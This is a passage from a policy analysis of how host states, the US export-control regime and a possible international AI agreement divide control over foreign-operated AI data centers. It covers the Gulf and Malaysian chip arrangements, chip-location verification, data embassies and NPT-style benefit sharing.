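An operator often answers to two governments. The CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, requires an American cloud company to give US authorities data it controls if they have a valid order, even when the server is abroad. The host state's data protection law may forbid the disclosure.

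Export law reaches further because it can still apply to a chip after the sale. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave the president power over exports with both civilian and military uses, and the House Republican Policy Committee cites it as the legal framework for AI exports. American controls cover advanced chips, anything that contains them and some of the memory they need, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). An owner may need a new American license to transfer a chip to someone else in the same town.

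A host state's own power over a foreign-operated data center is mostly the power to shut it down. It can do that in an afternoon, but it cannot run the machines without the operator's passwords, or keep them repaired and up to date for long without the supplier.

### What the Gulf agreements reveal

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Emirati AI company. Microsoft (2024) announced a binding Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement to accompany the investment. Despite its name, the agreement is a contract, which Microsoft later described as a "binding framework between two private companies", although both governments had a say in the drafting and Microsoft also consulted members of Congress. The two companies must meet or exceed American standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. They must also run know-your-customer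 checks to establish who each customer is and who stands behind it.

Microsoft also needed American licenses to bring its own chips into the Emirates, with further conditions on security. By late 2025 these licenses covered the equivalent of 81,900 Nvidia A100 chips, an older model. Going by 16-bit speed, that is about 26,000 H100-equivalents:

$$81{,}900 \times \frac{312}{989} \approx 26{,}000$$

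If Microsoft used all of them together at 40% of peak, they would perform about $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 100 days. An inspectorate enforcing almost any training limit researchers have proposed would want to inspect them.

A much larger project followed in May 2025, when the two countries' presidents unveiled a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 will build the campus, and American companies will run its data centers. According to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the computing power is reserved for large American cloud companies and "approved cloud service providers", but the document does not specify who approves them. The two governments promised to work together on customer checks.

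In November 2025, the United States allowed G42 and the Saudi AI company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the department's export-control office, monitors whether the companies comply. The statement does not list the requirements, and in January 2026 the Middle East Institute, a research group in Washington, urged the department to publish them.

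Saudi Arabia and the United States signed a separate AI partnership that week, covering chip supply, infrastructure and what the State Department called "building national capabilities" (MLex, *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia*, 2025). AGSI, an institute that studies the Gulf states, said the official language could look like "agreements to make agreements", but treated the chip approvals as the concrete part.

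G42 is also testing a system it calls the Common Operating Picture. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the system uses cryptography to track every job on a cluster and gives "US partners" a real-time view of American chips in the Emirates. The embassy is promoting the partnership, so its claims about how well the system works need independent confirmation. If they are accurate, American officials can already see more of what these chips do than an IAEA-style inspector would see by walking through the data center.

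| Arrangement | Who may use the chips | Who audits | Who may cut off service | What the host may inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42 | Customers who pass checks to American standards | The companies follow auditing standards; Microsoft names no auditor | Microsoft at its own sites; the US through licenses | No special right announced |
| Abu Dhabi campus | Large American cloud companies and approved providers | Both governments are to strengthen customer checks | The American operators; the US through licenses | No special right announced |
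| Chip sales to G42 and Humain | The two companies, on unpublished conditions | BIS monitors compliance | The US through licenses | No special right announced |
| Malaysian data centers | The operator's customers, with American limits on Chinese companies | Exporters and operators check customers; BIS enforces | The operator; the US through licenses | Whatever Malaysian law allows; a planned law would add disclosures |

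The entries on cutting off service are partly inference, because contracts may add other grounds for doing so. The last column does not mean that the Gulf governments have lost the right to inspect, since a state keeps its ordinary powers on its own territory unless it gives them up. The Emirates could also learn much through G42, which Microsoft calls the country's "sovereign AI company". But the announcements include some detail on what the United States may check and nothing on whether a host regulator may enter the same rooms. A poorer host without a national champion in the project would need a written right of entry.

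In July 2026, BIS moved the Emirates into a more trusted group of countries. However, Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that BIS approves individual companies for AI chips, not the country as a whole. Companies on BIS's list can receive certain chips without a license, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). An Emirati company that is not on the list gains much less from its country's new status.

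### The American rule of November 2026

Chinese companies cannot freely buy the most advanced American chips, but until recently they could rent them in other countries. Chinese customers dominate the market for rented AI computing in Southeast Asia, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026). A rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using "data centers in third countries" to get around existing restrictions, according to BIS (2026).

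Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule's two main parts for host states. Under the first, which applies worldwide, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

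"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic,

$$\text{TPP} \approx 989 \times 16 \approx 15{,}800, \qquad \frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760\ \text{chips}$$

A cluster of 760 H100s running at 40% of peak would perform about $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in 100 days, roughly a fortieth of $10^{26}$. Garcia Herrero thinks the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data center. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting work among buildings, because the rule counts sites that share workloads as one system.

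The rule also applies when a data center changes customers after the chips have arrived. A center that was already serving Chinese companies above the threshold has until 17 February 2027 to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legality of these earlier arrangements contestable.

The other part singles out Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. BIS cites a risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere, and requires a license to send advanced AI chips to these countries or transfer them within these countries, even if no Chinese customer is involved. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. A Malaysian company may therefore need a license for chips that an American competitor can install in Malaysia without one.

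The exemption for American operators treats companies differently within the host's own territory, a form of unequal permission that the NPT does not have. Washington can defend the exemption on the grounds that it has more legal power over American companies and can punish them more easily. That difference is relevant to preventing smuggling. But the exemption also gives American operators a commercial advantage, and as their market share grows, the host loses control over how the data centers are run.

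According to Huxiu, a Chinese business site, BIS will decide applications from the five countries case by case, looking at each country's export controls and how well it cooperates with BIS. A company's access to chips therefore depends partly on its government's conduct, which gives the government a strong reason to write the laws BIS would like.

Malaysia had already put its own export controls on American AI chips in 2025, under pressure from Washington. On 12 November 2026, four days before BIS released the text of the rule for public inspection, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said the government was considering a law to monitor data centers. Applicants would have to disclose who operated a site, where it was and how many AI chips it would bring in. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that Johari had no plan to investigate Speedmatrix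 and could not see what law would apply if the company was using the chips in its own data centers.

Six days later he told operators to comply with the American rule. At the time, Reuters was reporting that Malaysia was investigating Megaspeed's local unit. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) also reports that he promised to inform all 117 approved data center projects and to ask Washington what the licensing terms meant. He resisted on one point, saying "We cannot simply accuse" and that Malaysia had received no evidence of illegal re-exports.

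### Checking where chips are and who uses them

The Chip Security Act, a bill that members of the US Congress introduced in May 2025, proposed requiring a way to verify the location of export-controlled chips. One method uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. If the reply takes time $t$, the chip can be no farther away than

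$$d \leq \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where $c$ is about 300 km per millisecond. A reply within 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 300 km of the server. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 km from Singapore, could not answer a server in Singapore in less than about 17 milliseconds. A slow reply proves nothing, since the network may just be congested, and the method fails if somebody copies the secret key.

Verifying the location of chips is among the least intrusive checks for a host state, because it reveals no model weights or customer data. But it would have found nothing wrong in Johor, because the chips were reportedly in Malaysia and the complaint was about who used them from abroad.

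Malaysia plans a law that would check data center chips through their electricity use. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* warns that chips vary in how much power they draw, and that the lack of physical audits could undermine the law. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, so 1,000 of them should draw 0.7 megawatts when busy, before counting cooling and other equipment. If the meter shows half the expected figure, half the chips may be missing or may be idle, and someone has to count them on site to find out which.

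G42's tracking system is meant to identify the user as well as the location, so it reveals much more than location alone. An international inspectorate could use a similar system, but the host state would need to know who received the data. G42 currently intends its data for American recipients.

### Data embassies

Some states store data abroad without putting it under the host's control. In a **data embassy**, the host promises to treat another state's data roughly as it would treat that state's diplomatic premises. Estonia signed the first such agreement with Luxembourg in 2017, to keep backups of essential government records in case of an invasion or a cyberattack. Luxembourg provides the space, and its officials may not enter Estonia's part of the data center without Estonia's consent. The two countries made a separate treaty because ordinary diplomatic law, which protects embassies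 and their archives, was not written for server rooms.

A much broader Saudi draft law, published for comment in April 2025, would let a foreign government run a data center in Saudi Arabia under its own laws. Another version of this arrangement would let a commercial provider store customers' data under the law of a foreign state approved by Saudi Arabia. A bank could then rent Saudi computing power while its records stayed under, for example, French law.

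A host that grants this status gives up some territorial control voluntarily, and in Estonia's case the host did so through a published treaty with a clear purpose. The arrangement also deals well with the secrecy claim, since neither the host nor its courts can read the data. It would cause an AI inspectorate little trouble as long as it covered only backups, which need few AI chips.

A data embassy with several thousand chips would be a serious loophole, because the host would have promised the inspectorate access to its territory while also promising the guest state to keep everyone out. An AI agreement could avoid this conflict by protecting the embassy's data but not its hardware. Inspectors could then count chips and read power meters without the guest state's permission. They would still need its consent to see the computer logs, and it should have to promise that consent when it joins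 the agreement.

### An inspector at the door

Suppose an American company runs a data center with 10,000 H100s in a state outside the frontier. The host and the United States have both joined an AI agreement with inspections. An inspector who is a Chinese citizen asks to see the logs, and the host agrees. The operator refuses because its export license forbids giving Chinese citizens access to its systems, and it could lose its supply of chips if it violated the license. The objection is realistic because American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export to that person's country.

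The table shows who would be in breach under four possible wordings, taking each clause alone.

| Duty in the agreement | Operator refuses, host agrees | Host refuses, operator agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Each party shall provide access to every data center on its territory | Host | Host |
| Each party shall make every effort to secure access on its territory | Nobody, if the host has used all its legal powers | Host |
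| Each party shall provide access to data centers its companies operate anywhere | United States | United States, though it cannot overrule the host |
| No party shall impose conditions that obstruct an inspection | United States | Nobody |

A company is normally not a party to a treaty, so the operator itself breaches no international obligation in any of these cases. It may break the host state's law if that law requires companies to admit inspectors.

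The first wording is harsh on a host that has done what it could. The host could not cite the operator's contract as an excuse, because a state cannot justify breaking a treaty even by citing its own domestic law. The second wording is fairer to the host but may leave inspectors without the access they need. The host's police can force entry so that inspectors can count chips, but they cannot compel an engineer abroad to hand over a password.

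Negotiators who write "shall ensure access" might not get a guarantee of access. In 2011, judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea considered states' "responsibility to ensure" that seabed mining companies they sponsor obey the rules, and read the phrase as a duty to make serious efforts, not to succeed every time. A drafter who wants a guarantee should write "shall provide".

Responsibility is usually clearer when the operator is willing to admit inspectors but the host refuses. A company cannot get an international inspector past the host's border police. But if an agreement placed duties only on the operator's home state, the United States would be held responsible when another government refused inspectors access to a US-operated data center. An agreement therefore needs one clause on access to the host's territory and another on the supplier's export conditions. The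 supplier clause should require every export license to contain an exception for authorized inspections.

The host would be worst off if it joined and the United States did not. Only the first two wordings would then apply to anyone, and under the first, the host would be responsible for a refusal caused by American license conditions. A government that hosts American data centers would be wise to reject a strict duty of access unless the United States joins too.

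Existing deals could cause a similar conflict. The agreement between Microsoft and G42 is a contract between companies, so it cannot override a treaty. But if a host had made a binding agreement with the American government to keep certain foreigners out, and the AI agreement required it to let them in, it would have to break one of the two. The AI agreement should state which prevails.

### Foreign inspection without a treaty

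A critic could say that the United States already inspects foreign data centers without a treaty. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said G42's system could "allow American policymakers to have total transparency and assurance" about who used its clusters. BIS monitors G42 and Humain continuously. Neither the Emirates nor Saudi Arabia has announced a reciprocal right to inspect data centers in the United States.

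The critic can also point out that export controls lack the protections of an IAEA safeguards agreement, which limits inspectors' powers and lets the state take some disputes to arbitrators. BIS writes the export rules, decides who gets a license and investigates breaches. The information goes to one government, whose companies compete with the host's, and that government can change the conditions without the host's consent.

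Legally, the objection is weak. No country has a right to American chips, and a seller may set conditions. A government that approves a project knowing the terms is exercising its sovereignty, much as the *Wimbledon* judgment described. The United Arab Emirates already lets American border officers inspect travelers in Abu Dhabi before they fly to the United States, and few people would call that a violation of its sovereignty.

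The hosts also benefited from accepting the conditions. Microsoft expects to spend $15.2 billion in the Emirates between 2023 and 2029, and the embassy reports that the first advanced Nvidia chips for the partnership had arrived by May 2026. Helberg called G42's tracking system voluntary. Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, said "We are not hedging" and described reliance on American technology as a deliberate choice.

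How free such a choice is depends on the host's alternatives and when it learned the terms. The Emirates had money, energy and a close military relationship to bargain with, and China was competing for influence. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, written before the 2026 upgrade, reports that Emirati officials accepted the security reasons for the controls but were frustrated by how Washington applied them and classified their country. They kept negotiating, and the classification changed. That looks like real consent, even if the two sides were unequal.

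Malaysia consented to the November rule much less freely. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that investors had put nearly $100 billion into its data centers since 2021, including 123.5 billion ringgit for data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. Once the data centers were built, the government had little choice about the chips. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) cites bankers who reported that about half of the financing deals for new projects had stalled by 13 November, before the rule came out.

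Malaysian operators took a commercial risk, knowing that American export law applied to their chips and that Washington could tighten it. But accepting the risk of new rules is not the same as agreeing to them, and the Malaysian government told companies to obey the rule while it was still asking what the rule meant. The reply that hosts agreed by contract is weak for conditions added after they built, though it holds for those they knew beforehand.

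Even chips already in place depend on continuing permission. In May 2026 guidance on Chinese-owned companies abroad, BIS told genuine data center operators that they could keep using and servicing their equipment "until further notice", according to Holland & Knight (2026). A host state cannot plan a hospital system around permission that a foreign office may withdraw at any time. Advance notice, published criteria and a right of appeal would make the conditions much easier to defend. Host states, like anyone else, may send BIS comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, but they have no vote on it.

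These arrangements also have a narrower purpose than an AI agreement would. They are designed to keep Chinese companies from using American chips. An approved American company could pass every customer check and still carry out a training run that broke an international limit.

### Attacks on data centers in the Gulf

A foreign-operated data center can also expose its host to attacks in a war between other states. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, reports that attackers struck large data centers in the Gulf during hostilities in June 2026, on the grounds that the centers' computing power supported one side's military operations. Banking, payments, transport and logistics then failed in neighboring states that had no part in the conflict. The paper, from a Geneva peace foundation, gives only this brief account and cites a separate analysis for the evidence. It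 does not name the attackers, the operators or the countries affected, so the scale of the damage remains unclear.

The danger is easier to establish than the details. Drones had already damaged equipment at the Emirates' nuclear plant in May. The Emirates' access to chips was also connected to the war. When BIS eased export controls in July, its *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cited the country's support for "Operation Epic Fury", the American campaign against Iran. An enemy of the United States could take that as a reason to treat American computing in the Emirates as part of the war effort, whether or not a particular building did any military work.

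The host government may not know whether a foreign-operated data center has done military work. If the operator controls the logs and the supplier's conditions bar outsiders from seeing them, the government cannot easily tell its citizens, or an angry neighbor, what the machines are for. If the center is attacked, the host still has to put out the fire and restore banking services. An international inspector who could certify that a center did no military work might help, but an attacker could ignore the certificate, and many cloud centers serve civilian and military customers at once.

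A host could ask for the right to know about military customers before it approves a project, and could refuse them or move them to a separate site. It could also require the operator to keep copies of essential public services in another country, as Estonia does in Luxembourg. Stauffacher recommends spreading computing power across national and regional sites so that one attack does less harm. That would cost far more than renting space in a single large American-run center, and a small state would first need access to the chips.

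## Benefit sharing: access in exchange for accepting limits

A state that accepts inspectors and training limits will want to know what it gets in return. Many proposals answer with benefit sharing, which Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a paper from the research center GovAI, define as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic and social benefits. That definition covers three different kinds of promise:

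- **Aid.** A donor provides computing time because it wants poorer countries to prosper. It can stop when its priorities change, and the recipient owes nothing in return.
- **Payment for restraint.** A supplier provides computing time because the recipient accepts limits. If the supplier stops, the recipient can argue that its own side of the deal has lapsed.
- **An equal right.** Every party may use the technology on the same terms. No donor can withdraw the right, but it is worth little unless somebody also has a duty to supply the technology.

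The differences matter most when a new government in the supplying country wants to cancel the program. If access is aid, the government can end it without breaking any promise. If access is payment for accepting limits, ending it releases the recipient, at least morally, from limits that other countries may depend on. If access is an equal right, the government has to justify denying the other state something that already belongs to it.

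### What Article IV promised

Article IV of the NPT contains elements of all three. It includes the right to peaceful nuclear energy and the "fullest possible" exchange of technology, and it requires parties "in a position to do so" to help develop peaceful uses, with consideration for the needs of developing areas. It does not specify an amount, a price or a supplier, so it is hard to prove that any one country has broken it.

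The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), delivered at the NPT Review Conference in May, calls Article IV part of the treaty's "grand bargain", which suggests that states receive access in exchange for accepting limits. The statement also calls access an inalienable right, and developing countries usually defend it as one. G-77 and China (2026), a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, told the IAEA Board in June that technical cooperation should not be subject to "any form of conditionality".

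The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties' *The inalienable right to develop research, production and uses of nuclear energy* (2013) agrees that suppliers should require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material. It objects to suppliers also requiring an Additional Protocol, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not mention. Negotiators of an AI agreement could expect a similar response. States might accept conditions in the original agreement, but conditions that suppliers added later would look like an attempt to get a second concession for the same benefits.

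### The money: IAEA technical cooperation

The IAEA's technical cooperation program provides training, equipment and expert advice. The IAEA says the program supported 151 countries and territories in 2024, mainly in health, nutrition and agriculture.

Members fund most of the program voluntarily. The General Conference sets a yearly target for the Technical Cooperation Fund, and each member has a suggested share. IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Fund Allocation for 2025* (2024) set the target at €98 million. Contributions to the regular budget, which pays for most inspections, are mandatory. Under the rules in IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget*, they are normally due in full within thirty days of the agency's request.

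Developing countries therefore have a fair complaint about the funding method, because members are legally required to pay for inspections but not for benefits. The EU expressed the same priorities in its comments on the IAEA's 2027 budget, saying that the agency has legal obligations on safeguards and "must be resourced to meet them", but asking only that technical cooperation be "effective and needs-based".

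Even so, members have mostly paid. The IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025) shows payments of between 92% and 99% of the target every year from 2015 to 2024. Fifty members paid nothing in 2024, but their suggested shares came to less than 4% of the target, and more than half of that was Spain's. Payments reached 99.6% in 2025, according to the G-77 and China. The United States has a 25% share, so it must have paid nearly all of it, even though it was withholding money from other international bodies that year. The EU says its members and the European Commission gave the program more than €26 million in 2025.

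The program has grown little after inflation. Its total resources rose by a third, from €101.6 million in 2016 to €135.4 million in 2024, while prices in the euro area rose by about a quarter. The agency also gained members over that period. The 2024 total averaged less than €900,000 per country or territory, which is enough to equip a laboratory or train some doctors but far too little to buy a reactor. New resources fell in 2025.

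IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) projects €129.1 million for technical cooperation in 2026, compared with €171.4 million for verification in the regular budget. The difference is smaller than these figures suggest, because the regular budget also includes €31.1 million for managing technical cooperation. Inspectors also depend on donations, since the same document lists €40.2 million of verification work for 2026 that the regular budget does not cover. APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* attributes this dependence to the main donors' insistence on budgets that do not rise with inflation.

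The developing countries' better argument is that the funding is unpredictable. About 27% of the 2026 program, or €35 million, was to come from donations outside the Fund, which the G-77 and China do not consider a reliable source. A health ministry can't plan a ten-year cancer program around money that a donor might not offer next year.

### The technology: export controls and refusals

Money is little use to a country if nobody will sell it the equipment. The G-77 and China complain that some governments delay or deny equipment for technical cooperation projects and refuse visas to the people involved. The Non-Aligned Movement blames export control groups that are not open to every country, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets terms for buyers that have no vote in it.

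The longest argument is over uranium enrichment. The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties points out that the treaty does not prohibit transferring a technology on the grounds that it is sensitive, and only requires safeguards. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna claims a right to the full fuel cycle in *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (4)* (2026) and accuses a group of states of trying to "demonise" parts of it.

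The non-aligned governments have the better reading of what a state may build for itself, since Article IV does not exclude enrichment for peaceful purposes. But it does not oblige any particular country to sell an enrichment plant, so a state with a right to the technology may find no seller. The phrase "fullest possible" also leaves suppliers a lot of room to decide what is possible.

Access to ordinary power reactors has been much better. The United Arab Emirates and Egypt found suppliers, although Egypt refuses to sign an Additional Protocol. But the 2008 waiver for India made NPT membership look like a poor way to earn access.

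Overall, suppliers have kept the promise reasonably well for medicine, farming and electricity, but badly for technology that could help make a weapon. This division would be harder to make in an AI agreement, because the same chips can run a hospital's software and train a dangerous model.

### Why a leading state would share AI

Dennis and colleagues group the motives for sharing AI under economic growth, technological self-determination and geopolitics. Someone who wants growth in poorer countries may be satisfied with cheap access to good models, whoever owns them. Self-determination requires more, because a country must be able to develop, adopt and regulate technology without undue outside control. This suggests a need for local chips, local engineers and models that outsiders cannot switch off.

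A government with geopolitical motives might offer access to AI in order to recruit allies, win customers from a rival or persuade other states to adopt safety standards. It has a reason to prefer benefits it can take back, because these keep the recipient cooperative. The recipient would rather have benefits that can't be withdrawn, so the two sides can agree that AI should be shared and still disagree about the terms.

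Sharing might also reduce racing between states, because a state that expects a fair portion of the gains has less reason to take risks to get ahead. But Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which sharing technology has the reverse effect, because it narrows the gap and tempts a state that had given up to start competing. Sharing money or finished services is safer in this respect than sharing the means to build models.

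They also warn that a leading state could coerce others by restricting trade in a technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offering to relax the restriction as a benefit. MIRI's draft agreement, which makes chips easier to buy for members than for outsiders, is open to this criticism. A government can test an offer by comparing it with what it could have bought without the agreement, since anything it could have bought anyway does not compensate it for its restraint.

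### What there is to share

| Shared item | What the recipient gains | Whether the supplier can take it back | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Freedom to train and run its own models | Cloud time, immediately; delivered chips, with difficulty | Needs electricity, engineers and data; could support forbidden training |
| Access to models | Use of advanced AI without building it | Immediately | Dependence on the supplier; needs internet access |
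| Open weights | Lasting use and freedom to adapt the model | No | Possible misuse; needs chips to run |
| Money | Free choice of what to buy | Future payments only | Donors may break promises; recipients may spend it badly |
| Skills | Lasting ability to build for local needs | No | Emigration; limited use without compute |

Governments could share compute by pooling chips in a joint facility, as European states pooled money for the physics laboratory CERN, or by subsidizing cloud computing for developers in poorer countries. Dennis and colleagues count it as an advantage that a provider can adjust or withdraw cloud access as needed, which it is for the donor. They also think governments competing for chips will rarely want to give them away.

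A company could make its models easier to afford by charging less in poorer countries, as many software firms already do. In January 2025, a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription cost $240 a year, or 21% of average income in a country at the top of the World Bank's low-income range. Buyers in rich countries could get the lower price by disguising their location. A discount also would not reach the people without reliable internet, who make up about a third of the world's population.

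A supplier that publishes a model's weights cannot cut anyone off from it later. Stauffacher wants development banks to fund open models as public goods. His example is Apertus, a Swiss model whose developers published its weights, training data and methods. He argues that adapting such a model to local languages, laws and farming would bring most of the development value at a fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

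Cash is the most flexible benefit, since a country may need a water system more than access to AI. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits. The record of such promises is discouraging. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and assigned the excess to a nonprofit, but has since dropped the cap. Governments have not done much better. Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target in 2023.

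Training is the form of benefit sharing closest to what the IAEA already does. Its weakness is that trained people leave. Dennis and colleagues cite one count in which only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. Research grants tied to local universities might keep more researchers at home, particularly if those universities have enough compute for serious work.

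These benefits depend on one another. Donated chips, for example, are useless without electricity and engineers to run them. Stauffacher therefore recommends paying for energy, connectivity, compute and training as a package. That would cost much more than sending chips alone.

### Sharing without undoing the limit

Suppose a leading power gives a state 1,000 H100 chips in return for accepting a limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP per training run, as in MIRI's draft. At 40% of peak speed, the chips would reach the limit in

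$$t = \frac{10^{24}}{1{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} = 2.5 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 29\ \text{days}$$

A gift of chips would give the state the means to break the agreement within a month. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the chips closely, and the state might reasonably wonder whether the gift was a benefit, since it would have to open another building to foreigners.

Stauffacher's proposal, published by the ICT4Peace Foundation in July 2026, would lead to a very different result. His binding rules would cover only extreme risks, such as losing control of the most advanced systems, and only models above a threshold between $10^{26}$ and $10^{27}$ FLOP that also had exceptional capabilities. The same 1,000 chips would need about eight years to reach even the lower figure. A donor could hand them over with little worry, at least until better training methods allowed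 developers to build dangerous models with less compute. Because of that possibility, Stauffacher would have the UN's scientific panel review the threshold regularly.

A strict limit therefore takes more away from states outside the frontier, so they can fairly ask for more in return, but it also makes chips more dangerous to share. With a loose limit, compute is safe to share, but most of these states give up only training runs they could not have afforded. They then receive access mainly in exchange for signing and for any inspections they accept.

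Open weights raise a similar difficulty. A model that a developer trained legally may still help someone design a weapon, and nobody can recall the copies. A published model also gives others a head start, since training it further takes far less compute than starting from scratch. Sharing detailed training methods could be worse for an agreement based on FLOP counts, because a better method gets more capability out of the same number of operations.

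The safest benefit for the supplier to offer is supervised access to a model. The recipient sends questions to the model over the internet, while the supplier keeps the weights, screens for misuse and limits how much anyone can modify the model. This does very little to help the recipient train its own models. It also leaves the recipient's hospitals and tax offices dependent on a foreign company, whose government could threaten to cut them off during an unrelated dispute.

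The Non-Aligned Movement has a comparable worry about small modular reactors, a newer type that some suppliers hope to sell to developing countries. It insists that these reactors must not "redefine" access to nuclear energy or create new expectations that would disadvantage such countries. Supervised AI could have that effect, because once it was widely available, a supplier could refuse to sell chips on the grounds that nobody needed their own.

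One partial solution is for a supplier to deposit the weights of a capable but older model with a neutral body, which would release them if the service stopped. The recipient would need enough local chips to run the model, though running it for essential services can take far fewer than training a new one. Another is for several neighboring states to share a regional computing center that inspectors monitor continuously. Each state would then depend on its neighbors instead of a superpower, which only some governments would prefer.

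### Negotiating limits and access together

Stauffacher argues that most states will not accept binding rules on extreme risks if the countries with the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". He wants negotiators at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance to settle duties on extreme risks and access to the technology in a single deal. Outside the extreme risks, countries would cooperate voluntarily on technical standards and otherwise make their own rules. He models this on bank regulation after the 2008 crisis, when governments agreed on common standards for the banks whose failure could endanger the world economy and left most other banking rules to each country.

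He also argues that access to AI has to be "real, funded, and early", because many developing countries think Article IV of the NPT delivered too little. Early access matters because a training limit can bind a state on the day the agreement takes effect, while a regional computing center takes years to build. A state that has already accepted inspectors has less bargaining power if construction stops.

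However, if governments negotiate everything together and cannot agree on who pays for compute, they may also fail to agree on rules against catastrophic risks, even though those rules would be worth having without the compute. Governments could reduce that danger by starting the core limits among the countries that could soon break them, and by having other states' inspection duties begin when the first benefits arrive.

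### One clause in three wordings

Whether a promise of access survives a change of government depends heavily on its wording in the agreement. Suppose a supplier offers a state the output of 1,000 H100s, which is 8.76 million chip-hours a year. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, the offer is worth about $17.5 million a year. The supplier stops on 1 July, after delivering half the year's amount.

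| Wording | What the supplier has broken | What the state still receives |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier "shall endeavour to provide" computing time | Possibly nothing, if it can show some effort | Nothing |
| The supplier "shall provide 8.76 million chip-hours each year" | A clear duty, with a shortfall of 4.38 million hours by the end of the year | A claim worth about $8.8 million for that year |
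| A third party holds one year's supply and releases it as inspectors verify compliance | The duty to refill the reserve | Twelve more months of computing time |

A clause stating that a supplier "shall endeavour" to share benefits requires only an honest attempt. The supplier could cite a budget request that its parliament rejected as evidence of that attempt. The recipient state would still be bound by its own training limit, which is probably worded as "shall not". If negotiators use firm verbs for limits and soft ones for benefits, they will repeat the NPT's pairing of firm inspection duties with weaker sharing duties.

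**A fixed annual quantity** gives the state something to measure and a legal claim, but the claim may be hard to enforce. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* describes regular UN dues as a legal obligation that countries accept when they join, yet members still fail to pay. In January 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse" unless members, principally the United States, paid what they owed or agreed to change the UN's financial rules, according to Devex's *US funding pledge insufficient to avert UN financial woes*. The IAEA's voluntary Fund, by contrast, came within half a percent of its target in 2025, so legal obligations are not always paid more reliably than voluntary ones. With a legal obligation, however, the state can at least show that a supplier has defaulted.

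The state might want to suspend its own limits in response, as treaty law sometimes allows after a serious breach. But it can't suspend a training limit toward one country alone, because a dangerous model would threaten every party, including those that kept their promises. The agreement should offer another remedy, such as letting the state withhold its membership fees or suspending the supplier's vote until deliveries resume.

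A reserve held by a third party protects the state best in the short run. The IAEA provides a nuclear precedent. In 2010 and 2011 its Board approved mechanisms to assure countries of reactor fuel if their normal supply failed, and the agency now owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan.

Uranium can be stored for years, but computing time is lost if nobody uses it, so the third party would have to hold chips or money instead. A supplier could shut down a chip reserve on its own territory or refuse to repair one abroad. Money is easier to protect, but if prices doubled, a deposit meant to cover a year of computing would cover only six months. If the supplier and its allies controlled most of the world's chips, there might be no other seller at any price.

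An independent inspectorate would also have to certify that the state has complied, because a supplier that could block the certificate could default without admitting it. The agreement could also make each release of computing time automatic unless inspectors reported a violation by a fixed date. Otherwise a compliant state could lose its computing time because the inspectorate was short of staff.

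Developing countries might be suspicious even of a generous reserve. The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties wanted any nuclear fuel mechanism to preserve each state's right to develop its own fuel cycle, and in 2026 the Non-Aligned Movement was still urging caution. They feared that a guaranteed supply would be used as an argument against producing their own fuel. An AI agreement could address this concern by stating that using the reserve does not reduce a party's right to buy chips or train permitted models.

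### Whether benefits can settle a complaint about status

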